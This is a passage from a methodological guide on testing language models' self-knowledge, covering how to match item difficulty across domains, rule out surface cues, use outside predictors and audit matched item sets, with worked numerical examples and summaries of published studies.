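A gap of 12 percentage points remains after matching. If the model predicts success on every item, its predictions will be right about 59% of the time in A and 47% in B, and the researcher may report that the model's awareness of its own capabilities depends on the subject.

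A second round of answers can reveal the problem, but the first can't, because the researcher chose items that scored exactly 50% in it. With 100 items per domain and ten new answers per item, the expected averages are 59% and 47%, and the standard error of the gap due to sampling noise is at most about 2.2 points.

Collecting more answers before selecting the items shrinks the gap. The figures below continue the example. They assume that true success rates in each domain follow a beta distribution, which is a common choice for proportions and makes the formula above exact.

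| Answers per item | Reliability | True rate in A | True rate in B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 59.0% | 47.0% | 12.0 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 55.3% | 48.2% | 7.1 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 52.4% | 49.2% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 51.2% | 49.6% | 1.6 |

A remedy that takes less work is to select items on their expected true rate. With ten answers per item, that means choosing items whose observed rates average about 37% in A and 54% in B, which both correspond to a true average of 50%. The researcher should not repair a poor match by dropping items whose second-round rates were unexpectedly high or low, because that would be selecting on noise again, and only a third round could show whether it had worked.

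Repeating the same prompt measures only the noise from sampling. In Li and Ni's experiments, scoring was deterministic, so repeating a prompt gave identical results, but difficulty still changed with the wording. The second round has to include other wordings if the findings are meant to hold for them.

### Item response theory as an alternative

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

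*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. A two-parameter version replaces *θ* − *b* with *a*(*θ* − *b*), where *a* describes how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones.

Estimating difficulty from other models' results requires only one answer per item from each of many models, and public leaderboards already hold such results. Kordi and colleagues used leaderboard results to sort each benchmark's items into ten equal groups by difficulty. Qwen3 models whose results were not used in the estimates did steadily worse from the easiest group to the hardest.

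That result concerns groups of items, and the method is less dependable for single items and single models. Both versions assume that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item, which can't be true of the two Mistral models. Luo and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each model and item a position on a map and lowering the predicted chance of success as the distance between them grows. The theory also assumes that, given a model's ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that a model's lack of memory between items doesn't guarantee this. For example, if two questions depend on the same obscure fact, a model will tend to get both right or both wrong.

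The sharpness parameter *a* seems to depend heavily on wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated it for the same questions in different languages, and the estimates correlated at only about 0.10 on average.

To compare subject domains, the researcher has to match items on predicted success rather than difficulty (*b*), with the model's ability estimated separately for each domain. If a model's ability is 1 in history and −0.5 in chemistry, its expected success on items with a difficulty of 0 is 73% in history and 38% in chemistry. If the researcher fits each domain separately, as Kordi and colleagues did with their benchmarks, even the zero points of the two scales may differ. Item response theory is best used to choose promising items from a large pool. The model under test then answers the chosen items repeatedly.

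### Matching performance in human research

Psychologists ran into this problem when they asked whether people who judge their own memory well also judge their own perception well. Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues (2018), in *Human Metacognition Across Domains*, warn that the same person's confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better on an easy task than on a hard one, so a difference in performance can be mistaken for a difference in metacognition. They combined 19 experiments and found that metacognitive ability correlated at 0.55 between perceptual tasks, but at only 0.09 between memory and perception.

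Experimenters often equalise performance with a staircase, which makes the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after each mistake. It settles at the difficulty where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50%. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, then *p*² = 0.5 and *p* is about 71%. *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* used staircases for both memory and perception. The memory staircase changed how many images people had to memorise, and the perception staircase changed the difference between the numbers of shapes in two colours.

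Researchers can't directly adjust the difficulty of a history question, so when they test language models they have to select questions by difficulty. However, a model can answer the same question 50 times without remembering its earlier attempts, which no person can do.

The matching has to be equally good in every domain. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, a meta-analysis, found that researchers had been able to equalise performance between groups in studies of perception but not in studies of other abilities, so it could not separate the effect of the domain from the effect of matching. A difference between domains is more convincing if it remains after good matching. Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, matched memory and perception tasks for both stimuli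 and performance, and still found that metacognition was more efficient for memory than for perception.

"Efficient" here refers to a common alternative to matching, which is to divide meta-*d*′ by *d*′. *d*′ measures how well a person does the task, and meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that would produce the person's confidence ratings if their metacognition were perfect, so the ratio is meant to remove the effect of performance. Cacioli argues that the ratio doesn't carry over to open-ended questions, because it requires a choice between two alternatives. Without such a choice, both measures come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and the ratio stays near 1 however good or bad the model's metacognition is.

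The cleanest way to match difficulty is to keep the items the same and change something else. Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence before and after training it on confidence tasks. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose by 0.17, while accuracy barely changed, so the gain can't be due to the questions becoming easier for the model.

### What equal accuracy leaves unmatched

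Staircases mix trials of different difficulty, which can inflate measures of metacognition, and selected items have the same problem. In *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, Rahnev and Fleming (2019) imagine a person who sees nothing in half the trials and guesses, and sees perfectly in the other half. Accuracy is 75%, and the person can easily tell which answers to trust. This is much harder for someone who scores 75% on trials that are all moderately difficult. They then reanalysed data from 31 people who had gone through a staircase. Performance on trials at each person's most common difficulty level was about the same as on all trials together, but all five measures of metacognition were higher when the levels were mixed.

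The effect can be far larger with language models, because their item pools often include very easy and very hard items. Suppose the model has a 95% success rate on half the items in domain A and 5% on the other half, but 50% on every item in domain B. Its average accuracy is 50% in both domains. A model that can only distinguish the two halves of A can still predict whether it will succeed there with 95% accuracy, while no predictor can average better than 50% in B.

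Rahnev and Fleming recommend using a single difficulty level, or analysing each level separately and averaging the results. This works for tests of metacognition, because once the model has answered, it may be able to identify whether its answer is right. Tests of capability awareness need a different design, because if the model has a 50% chance of success on every item, there are no differences to predict before it answers. These tests should include items from several difficulty bands, in the same proportions in each domain.

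Two domains can also have the same accuracy but differ in how many correct answers are guesses. On questions with four options, a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest scores ⅓ + ⅔ × ¼ = 50%. On open questions, where guessing rarely works, a model needs to know about half the answers to score the same. On the four-option test, a third of the model's correct answers are lucky guesses, and it can't predict which guesses will be right, however good its self-knowledge. Using the same answer format and number of options in both domains avoids this problem.

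Questions that a model answers equally accurately can also differ in how its wrong answers are spread. Suppose a model gets each of two questions right on 40% of attempts. Its wrong answers to the first are scattered over a dozen possibilities, while its wrong answers to the second are all the same. Taking the model's most common answer would work for the first question and fail for the second. *When More Sampling Hurts* separates a model's ability to reach a correct answer at all from its tendency to give that answer most often. Researchers can record how often the most frequent wrong answer occurs and match questions on that as well.

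The number of reasoning steps matters too. A model can score 50% because it half-remembers a single fact, or because it must complete ten steps, each with a 93% chance of success. Errors in a long calculation may be harder to foresee and easier to find afterwards. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a model's success from its internal activity before it answered. The classifier's discrimination score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.78 with little reasoning to 0.64 with a lot. But the model's accuracy also rose, and a more flexible classifier still reached 0.76, so the drop doesn't clearly show that success is less predictable when reasoning is long.

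### Difficulty across kinds of self-knowledge

Success rates give subject domains a common scale, but no such scale exists for comparing self-recognition with capability awareness. An authorship item is hard when both writers would have produced much the same text, while a prediction item is hard when the model's success rate is close to 50% or when the item looks easier than it is. The earlier question about the planet with the shortest day could be trivial as a prediction item and impossible as an authorship item, because a model that always answers "Jupiter" can safely predict success but has no basis for identifying whether it or another model wrote that one word.

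Published scores can be on different scales even within a single study. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) scores four of its six tasks by accuracy, one by the agreement between confidence and accuracy, and one by a weighted score for the path the model takes. A score of 0.9 on one task may therefore not be as hard to reach as 0.9 on another.

Several substitutes are available, and each makes a different thing equal.

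| Substitute | What it equalises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same tasks and texts in both tests | Topic, length and reading load | How hard each judgement is |
| Equal control-condition scores | How hard it is to follow the prompt and give an answer | How hard the self-knowledge part is |
| Equal performance by an outside predictor | How far someone without self-knowledge could get | How much more there is to know |

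Equal control scores are weakest as evidence of equal difficulty when the control questions differ. If a model answers "Does this solution use recursion?" and "Does this task involve sorting?" correctly 90% of the time each, it can evidently handle both prompts, but recognising a solution may still be harder or easier than predicting success on a task.

An outside predictor, such as a second model or a simple program that uses only the text, comes closer to what the researcher needs. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried a program based on word frequencies. Its predictions correlated with GPT-OSS-20B's success rates at 0.42 when the model reasoned briefly and 0.25 when it reasoned at length. Researchers therefore need to train a new predictor for each model and setting, and separate ones for authorship and success.

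Even with a well-trained predictor, gains on the two tests are hard to compare because the maximum possible scores can differ. In an invented example, the predictor scores 60% on both tests and the model scores 70% on both. Perfect self-knowledge would give 100% on authorship but only 80% on success, because many of the tasks have middling success rates. The model's 10-point gain is therefore a quarter of the possible improvement over the predictor on authorship and half of it on success. Using only very easy and very hard tasks brings both maximums close to 100% but has the drawback described earlier. It is safer to claim that a model beats the predictor at one kind of self-knowledge and not at another than to claim that it is twice as good at one.

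### A set for each model or one set for all

If difficulty depends on the model, building a separate set for each model is right when the question is whether one model's self-knowledge differs between history and chemistry. Separate sets make it harder to compare models. If the items a strong model answers correctly half the time are research-level problems, and those a weak model answers correctly half the time are school exercises, a difference between their scores may come from the items.

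A single set shared by all models avoids this and takes less work to build. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated item difficulty from 12 models, then repeated the estimates with each model left out in turn. The new estimates always correlated with the originals at about 0.91 or higher, so the pooled estimates don't depend much on any one model. They can still be a poor guide to how hard the items are for an individual model. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the correlation between two models' correctness on the same items was only 0.40 to 0.52, though some of that weakness is due to noise.

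A common set can also contain too few useful items. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese fortune-telling, 44.86% of the questions were answered correctly by all six models and 8.19% by none. Discarding those questions would remove over half the benchmark. The paper also warns that selecting items by the models' results can change the spectrum of difficulty.

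A compromise is to measure every model on one large pool, then look for a common set whose domains match in difficulty within each model. The models don't need equal success rates. If one averages 70% in both history and chemistry and another averages 50% in both, and each model's items are spread across the bands in the same way in both domains, the researcher can compare domains within each model and then check whether the difference varies between models. With many models, there may be no such set. The researcher can then compare domains using a separate set for each model, and also run a common set that is not fully matched to check whether the pattern depends on the choice of items.

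## Ruling out surface cues in capability and confidence tests

Two sets of questions can have the same success rates in every difficulty band and still differ in how hard they look. A long maths problem full of symbols looks hard, whereas a question about an obscure footballer's birthplace reads much like one about a famous footballer's. If a model fails the questions that look hard, it can predict those failures from the questions' appearance. Length and symbols are then surface cues, features of the prompt that allow a model to answer a self-knowledge question correctly without self-knowledge.

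In an invented example, a model reliably answers 50 of 100 maths questions and 50 of 100 history questions, and reliably fails the rest. It predicts failure whenever a question is long.

| | Maths | History |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions among the 50 it fails | 40 | 28 |
| Long questions among the 50 it answers correctly | 10 | 22 |
| Correct predictions | 80 of 100 | 56 of 100 |

The model seems to know its limits much better in maths, although the two sets are equally hard for it and the rule contains no information about the model.

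Cues can also lower a score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Rhodes and Castel in which people studied words in large and small print. They were more confident that they would remember the large words, but this confidence had little relation to what they remembered.

### The area under the ROC curve

Studies of capability awareness and metacognition often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of successes with predictions above a threshold against the share of failures with predictions above it, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

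Suppose a model gives chances of 80% and 60% to two tasks that it solves, and 70%, 60% and 40% to three that it fails. That makes six pairs of a success and a failure. The 80% is higher than the chances for all three failures, while the 60% is higher than one and equal to another. Counting the tie as half, the area under the ROC curve is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

The area depends only on the order of the predictions. Adding 15 points to all five would leave it at 0.75, so a badly overconfident model can still score well. A model that gives every task the same chance of success scores 0.5, however many tasks it solves.

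The area under the ROC curve should be calculated separately for each subject. A model that does better in history than in maths can score above 0.5 on the pooled questions by giving 80% confidence to every history question and 40% to every maths question, even though these ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones within either subject.

### Difficulty that all models share

In their test on Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues warned models that a failure after a confident prediction would be very costly. The models were still overconfident, but most had an area under the ROC curve above 0.5. Discrimination improved with general capability among the Claude models, but not among the GPT or Llama models.

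These results don't separate self-knowledge from a general sense of how hard a task is, because Barkan and colleagues did not control for the tasks' difficulty for other models. The problem is more severe in the contracts experiment. To give every model a 50% chance on each contract, they used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. The right contracts to accept were therefore the same for every model, and a model that knew only how hard each task was for models in general could have made the maximum profit. The other 676 tasks, on which the models' results differed, would have been more informative about self-knowledge.

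The experiment is better evidence on its main question, whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine contracts in a row and could see how its earlier ones had turned out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious, learning to accept only about half, and its profits rose, but it became no better at telling which tasks it could do.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software-repair tasks, each with up to 70 tool calls (steps in which the model runs a command). The models estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting their work. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten models, discrimination was significantly better after submission than at the first step.

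The task description stays the same throughout, so its surface features can't explain why the forecast improves between the first step and the last. But error messages and test results build up as the model works, and anyone reading them could revise the forecast. The natural control is a second model that reads the same transcript and predicts whether the first will succeed.

Ezra and colleagues asked models to rank four multiple-choice questions from easiest to hardest for themselves, with the answers shown. Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The true order placed questions the model answered correctly before those it got wrong, and broke ties by the number of tokens (word fragments) the model wrote. The models answered 80% to 88% of the questions correctly on average, so token counts decided roughly 70 to 80% of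 the pairs, assuming success on one question is independent of success on another. The test therefore mostly measured whether models could predict which answers would be longest. The questions ranged from abstract algebra to high-school geography, and a model needs little self-knowledge to predict that an algebra question will take a longer answer.

Another of their tests shows how a cue can mislead. Models predicted whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some of which concerned crime or danger. When nearly all the models were wrong, it was usually because they had predicted that they would not answer but then did. This pattern would arise if they judged requests by how sensitive the topic looked. (The models themselves also decided whether their replies counted as answers, which could have affected the result.)

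### Answering or delegating

Ackerman designed the Delegate Game, in which a model answers a question or hands it to a teammate, partly to make surface cues less useful. The model first takes a baseline test of multiple-choice or short-answer questions on either science or general facts. The experimenter also records the probabilities the model gave to the options, if the provider supplies them. The game prompt then opens with a history of 50 other questions. It shows the model's earlier answers without marking them right or wrong, and shows whether the teammate got each question right but not what the teammate answered.

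The teammate is fictitious, and its apparent ability depends only on the history. If the history marks it correct on 20 of the 50 questions, it appears to be right 40% of the time, and the model should delegate any question it has less than a 40% chance of answering correctly. Ackerman varied this level but gives no rule for choosing it. A sensible level is close to the model's own average accuracy, so that answering everything and delegating everything score about the same. If the teammate is far stronger or weaker, the best choice is the same on nearly every question, and the decisions provide little information. Almost all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some were very reluctant to delegate even to one with a perfect record.

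Ackerman then controlled statistically for features that might make a question look hard. The controls included the field and a human difficulty rating for the science questions, and the topic and type of answer for the factual ones. Ackerman also controlled for each question's length and percentage of non-alphabetic characters in both sets. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman added the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

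The earlier maximum of 0.3, between baseline correctness and the decision to answer, is a partial correlation, which measures the relation that remains after removing what the controls can explain. But correctness is only a rough guide to a model's confidence, because a model can be unsure of an answer that turns out to be right. Ackerman also used entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option and high when it spreads probability evenly across the options. The partial correlation with entropy reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which is stronger evidence that these models act on a signal of their own uncertainty.

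The visible features often predicted delegation as well as correctness or entropy did, and sometimes better. They were also poor guides to when to delegate, since nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with *higher* baseline accuracy. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those questions.

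The game does reduce reliance on cues compared with simpler methods. When Ackerman just asked models how confident they were, their ratings followed the visible features more closely and usually followed entropy less closely. Models' choices in a version without a teammate, where they could pass on a question, were also more closely tied to general difficulty.

Ackerman's controls don't include other models' success on the same questions, so it is unclear how much of the remaining signal would survive better controls. One control, the model's estimate of how many graduates know a fact, may also remove some real self-knowledge, because the model could base that estimate on how easily it recalls the fact.

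### Anticipating the answer itself

A question's apparent difficulty may indicate whether a model will answer correctly, but not which option it will choose. Ackerman's second method, the Second Chance Game, tests whether the model can predict its own choice. The model sees a question from the baseline test without its earlier answer, is told (sometimes falsely) that the answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. To avoid repeating its earlier answer, it needs some idea of what that answer was.

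Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman measured how often they did so when told that their response had been "lost in transmission". If *g* is the rate of change in the game and *n* is the rate with the neutral message, the score is

(*g* − *n*) / (1 − *n*)

For example, if a model changed 50% of its answers in the game and 20% with the neutral message, its score would be 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A model that anticipated perfectly would score 1.

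A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically. Ackerman checked for these strategies in the models that reveal token probabilities. A model that chose at random would do no better than chance on the questions it had first got wrong, and one that picked implausible options would not favour its original second choice. A model that answered more erratically would have higher entropy than before. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had raised scores that none of these strategies could explain on both sets of multiple-choice questions. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

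The models also ranked differently than in the Delegate Game, so predicting whether one's answer will be right and predicting what that answer will be may be separate abilities. Most models may find the same option the most plausible, which leaves one public cue. A useful control would be to tell a second model that the first had answered wrongly and measure how often the second avoids the first model's original answer.

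### Teaching the model invented facts

Another approach is to control what the model knows. Park and colleagues began with real trivia questions, putting each one to the model twice, in separate prompts. One prompt asked for the answer and the other asked whether the model knew it, so the self-assessment could not draw on an answer just written. They measured discrimination by

*d*′<sub>type2</sub> = *Φ*<sup>−1</sup>(hit rate) − *Φ*<sup>−1</sup>(false alarm rate)

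The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model output "yes, I know", and the false alarm rate is the corresponding share of wrongly answered questions. The function *Φ*<sup>−1</sup> converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means no discrimination, and Park and colleagues describe a score of about 1 as moderate.

Simple agreement would have been a misleading measure here. Gemini 3 Flash's self-assessments matched its results on 90.7% of questions, but it had answered 92.7% correctly, so agreement would have been higher if it had always said yes. The published figures imply that it said yes to about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, for a *d*′<sub>type2</sub> of 0.68.

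Park and colleagues then trained small open models to assess themselves better. They made random changes to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), gave each altered copy a point for a right answer and another for a matching self-assessment, and moved the weights towards the changes that scored best. Qwen2.5 3B's score rose from 0.29 to 1.02. But the training could have taught the model to recognise which trivia questions look hard, or which names are familiar.

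To test this, Park and colleagues used FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of them, which raised its accuracy from about 1% to 52%, but its *d*′<sub>type2</sub> was only 0.20. The self-assessment training, which used only the real trivia and none of these questions, raised *d*′<sub>type2</sub> to 0.65 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 51%. Because the events were invented, the model could not have used its earlier reading about the real world to work out which answers it had learned.

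This is good evidence that apparent difficulty and prior familiarity don't fully explain the result, at least for one small model. But the model could have relied on a different kind of familiarity. It had seen the questions in the taught half during training, so it could have said yes to any question whose wording it recognised, without checking whether it could recall the answer. An outsider reading a question would not know whether the model had seen it, but recognising a question is different from knowing that one has the answer.

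A crossed version could reduce this problem. The researcher invents 200 towns and mentions each one equally often in the training texts. One copy of the model learns the founding years of the first 100 and the rivers of the rest, and a second copy learns the reverse. The researcher then asks both copies for all 200 founding years, in new wording, and separately asks whether they know them. If each copy knows only the years it was taught, a rule based only on the question that scores an area of *a* for one copy will score 1 − *a* for the other, averaging 0.5. Any higher average must come from what the copies learned. However, a model may store facts from brief extra training differently from those it learned originally, so a good result with invented facts might not carry over to real ones.

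### Building an outside predictor

Most tests have to use real questions, and there the researcher can use an outside predictor, with no access to the model's internal states or self-assessments, to measure how much the cues give away. Training a second model on the first one's behaviour is an elaborate way to build one, but an ordinary statistical classifier is cheaper. The procedure is as follows:

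1. Record the tested model's success on every item.
2. List what an outsider could know: the question's text, topic, length and format, any human difficulty rating, and the success of other models on the same item. Leave the tested model out of that last figure.
3. Split the items into five parts. Train the predictor on four of them and have it forecast success on the fifth, then rotate until every item has a forecast. Keep near-duplicate questions in the same part, or the predictor can memorise them.
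4. Calculate the area under the curve for these forecasts.
5. Fit a second predictor that uses the outside forecast and the model's own prediction together, again testing it only on items it was not trained on. The improvement is what the model's prediction adds.

The choice of features in the second step can change the conclusion. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task, then rate their answers on several scales, including confidence, ability and effort. They measured how much each rating improved predictions of success using McFadden's pseudo-*R*², which is 1 minus the ratio of the predictor's log-likelihood to that of a baseline that always predicts the overall success rate. It is 0 when the predictor fits no better than the baseline, and rises as the fit improves. They first controlled for the lengths of the prompt and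 the response. In a separate analysis, they controlled for how hard Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the tested models, rated each item for a language model and for a graduate.

| Self-rating, on the standard tasks | Gain over length | Gain over the outside difficulty ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.088 | 0.0075 |
| Ability | 0.061 | 0.0077 |
| Confidence | 0.058 | 0.0098 |

With length as the only control, the self-ratings seem to add a good deal of information, but between 83% and 91% of that gain disappears when they are compared with another model's assessment of the questions. The rest is statistically significant in most of the models, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues see it as preliminary evidence of deeper monitoring. They also note that larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings depend on the model as well as the task. But a model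 that subtracted two points from every effort rating would produce the same pattern without getting any better at spotting its own mistakes. The models also ranked the tasks by effort in much the same order (agreement was 0.83, where 1 is perfect), as they would if they were mostly tracking shared difficulty.

### An outside predictor at 0.72 and a model at 0.75

Suppose the outside predictor reaches an area under the ROC curve of 0.72 and the model's own predictions reach 0.75 on the same items. The difference of 0.03 alone doesn't show how much self-knowledge the model has, because what its predictions add depends on how far they overlap with the outside predictor's. This invented example assumes that both sets of predictions follow normal distributions, with equal spread for successes and failures. Overlap here means the correlation between the two sets, calculated among successes alone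 or failures alone.

| Correlation between the two sets of predictions | Area when combined | Gain over the outside predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The best combination of the predictions can't do worse than the model's predictions alone, so the gain is at least 0.03. A model that scores below the outside predictor can still add information. With an area of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.2, it would raise the combined area to 0.76.

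A gain doesn't prove self-knowledge, because the model may have used a public cue that the outside predictor missed. Suppose the combined area is 0.79, and adding other models' results to the predictor raises its own area from 0.72 to 0.78. If the combined area stays at 0.79, the gain shrinks from 0.07 to 0.01, and most of what looked like self-knowledge was difficulty shared across models. Any claim of self-knowledge is therefore relative to a particular predictor, and a report should list that predictor's features. In a comparison of subject domains, the predictor needs equally good features and as many training items in each domain, or the model will seem more self-aware wherever the predictor is weaker.

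Detecting small gains also requires many items. With 200 successes and 200 failures, the standard error of each area is about 0.025, nearly as large as the difference between 0.72 and 0.75. Comparing both sets of predictions on the same items usually helps, because some of the error is shared.

The researcher can also use the outside forecasts to choose the items. In the maths example at the start, the model failed 40 long questions and 10 short ones, and answered 10 long and 40 short ones correctly. Taking ten questions from each group reduces the accuracy of the length rule from 80% to 50%. Grouping the questions by whether the outside predictor expects failure, instead of by length, applies the same method to all the measured cues at once. But the set then contains only 40 questions, and half of them were chosen because they look easier or harder than they are for the model, so it no longer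 represents ordinary maths.

### Why a model might be right to use cues

Removing surface cues can seem unfair. A person who declines to translate a Finnish contract because they don't know Finnish has judged their limits correctly just by seeing what language it is in. If a model predicts that it will fail to multiply two 12-digit numbers because the numbers are long, its prediction may be just as reasonable.

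This objection is right if the test is about usefulness. Bhattacharyya and colleagues judge self-ratings by how well they predict failure. In one of their experiments, models could decline hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline after considering how much effort a question would take, it got 39.4% of the questions it answered right. That improvement helps a user whether it came from internal monitoring or from surface cues in the questions.

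Park and colleagues ask whether a model has access to its own state of knowledge, so they treat visible difficulty as a confound. They accept that using visible difficulty can make a model more reliable, but a model could do this without that access.

There is also a middle case, because the Finnish example involves a real fact about the person. A model may have learned during training that it is bad at long multiplication, and Ackerman acknowledges that this kind of knowledge could explain some success in the Delegate Game. Two outside predictors can help identify this case. One is trained only on other models' results, so it captures general difficulty. The other is also trained on the tested model's own past results. If the model's predictions add information to the first predictor but not the second, the model seems to know its typical strengths and weaknesses. If they add information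 to both, the model may have information about the particular question that is not in the question's text or the model's past results. A test of internal access should look for this second outcome.

For a test of usefulness, the raw area under the curve is the more relevant score, and the questions should keep the cues they would have in the model's real work. A model that relies on these cues may do well on such a test but fail on a new kind of task where they mislead it. In Ackerman's game, for example, cues misled models into giving away numerical questions they were good at.

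## Checking the match and adjusting for what remains

Even careful matching only covers the features the researcher thought of. An audit checks whether the groups really are alike in those features, and it may reveal others. It has five steps:

1. Tabulate every measurable feature by group.
2. Report a standardised difference for each feature, and compare the whole distributions.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the groups apart from their text alone.
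4. Have people read a sample without knowing which group each item belongs to.
5. Fix the item list before asking the models any self-knowledge questions.

An item swapped in at a late step has to go through the earlier ones too.

### Tables and distributions

In an invented self-recognition test, the researcher has 20 answers by the model and 20 by a rival. The audit table begins like this:

| Feature | Model's answers | Rival's answers | Standardised difference |
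|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, mean (standard deviation) | 48 (15) | 40 (15) | 0.53 |
| Sentences, mean (standard deviation) | 3.0 (1.0) | 2.9 (1.0) | 0.10 |
| Share containing a list | 30% | 25% | 0.11 |

The standardised difference is the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, which puts all the features on one scale. (For a share *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).) As a rule of thumb, medical researchers often treat values below 0.1 as small, and length is clearly unbalanced here.

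Two groups of answers can have the same mean on a feature and still be easy to tell apart. If the model's answers all had about 45 tokens, while half of the rival's had 20 and half had 70, the standardised difference in length would be zero. But the model could reject all the 20-token and 70-token answers as someone else's. A histogram of each feature would show the problem.

Groups can also match on each feature separately but differ in how the features combine. Suppose one group contains long history questions and short maths questions, and the other contains short history questions and long maths questions. Topic and length both match, and the difference appears only in a table of topic by length.

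### A classifier that sees only the text

A text classifier can find differences that nobody thought to tabulate. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a standard classifier as a baseline for detecting concepts such as toxicity. It counts the words and word pairs in each text, gives less weight to those that occur in many texts, and fits a logistic regression. A researcher can train the same kind of classifier to predict an item's group, then measure the area under the ROC curve on items held out from training.

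A classifier can succeed with very little information. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used six features related to negation, hedging and length to separate correct from incorrect answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The classifier never saw the questions, but its area under the curve was 0.715. On HaluEval QA, where false answers averaged 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3, the area was 0.973.

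A low area is weaker evidence, because the classifier may have missed a real difference. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the area for toxicity was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled training texts but 0.836 with 500. With only 40 texts, a classifier that uses counts of thousands of different words could easily miss a difference, so a few chosen features are a better input.

The classifier will always find the words that carry the construct if it is given complete prompts. If one template asks "Did you write this summary?" and the other asks "Is this summary fully accurate?", the word "write" identifies the group, as it should. The researcher therefore has to mask these words. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks*, warn that a masking placeholder can itself create a cue when it is more common in one group. Putting the same placeholder in the same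 position in both templates avoids this problem because it restores their shared skeleton.

Masking a list of words can also leave the cue in place. Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses from patients' histories. It was right 55.9% of the time with the diagnosis words included and 55.8% with them deleted. Related words remained, such as "melena", which means dark stools caused by bleeding. When comparing history prompts with chemistry prompts, no list would be long enough, because words like "treaty" and "sodium" belong to the subjects themselves. The classifier should then use only features that ought to match, such as length, punctuation and format.

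If a single feature differs between the groups by *d* standard deviations and follows a normal distribution in each, the area is

*Φ*(*d*/√2)

where *Φ* converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. A difference of 0.1 gives an area of 0.53, and the 0.53 for length in the invented test gives 0.65. Because the area is the chance that one of the model's answers is longer than one of the rival's, always claiming the longer answer would score about 65% in a pairs test.

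To see what area could arise by chance, the researcher can shuffle the group labels many times and retrain the classifier each time. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016), in *The Classification Permutation Test*, turned this into a formal test of balance. *New multivariate tests for assessing covariate balance in matched observational studies* (2016) also shuffles labels, and describes its standard as the balance of a randomised experiment. This standard is lenient for small sets, because with 20 items per group, random assignment alone produces a standardised difference of more than 0.3 on any given feature about a third of the time.

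### Human readers and a fixed list

People notice things that word counts miss, such as sarcasm or a question that makes no sense. Two readers can each sort a few dozen masked items into two piles and write down how they decided. If they do better than chance, their notes may help identify the remaining difference.

The researcher should then fix the list of items before computing any self-knowledge scores, because someone who has seen a disappointing score can nearly always find an item that looks badly matched and remove it. Matching on difficulty requires the model's answers to the items, so the researcher collects those earlier.

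Zhu and colleagues went further and wrote down the hypothesis, main measure, decision rule and response to failure before each registered test. In one test, they compared how well two versions of a case text predicted the diagnosis. The main measure, the average probability given to the right diagnosis, showed no difference, although accuracy rose from 35.7% to 49.1%. The probabilities came from two classifiers with different calibration, so they weren't comparable. Zhu and colleagues still reported the hypothesis as unsupported and treated the accuracy result as secondary. Because calibration can differ between classifiers, an audit that compares them should use accuracy or the area under the curve.

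### Why a non-significant test doesn't prove a match

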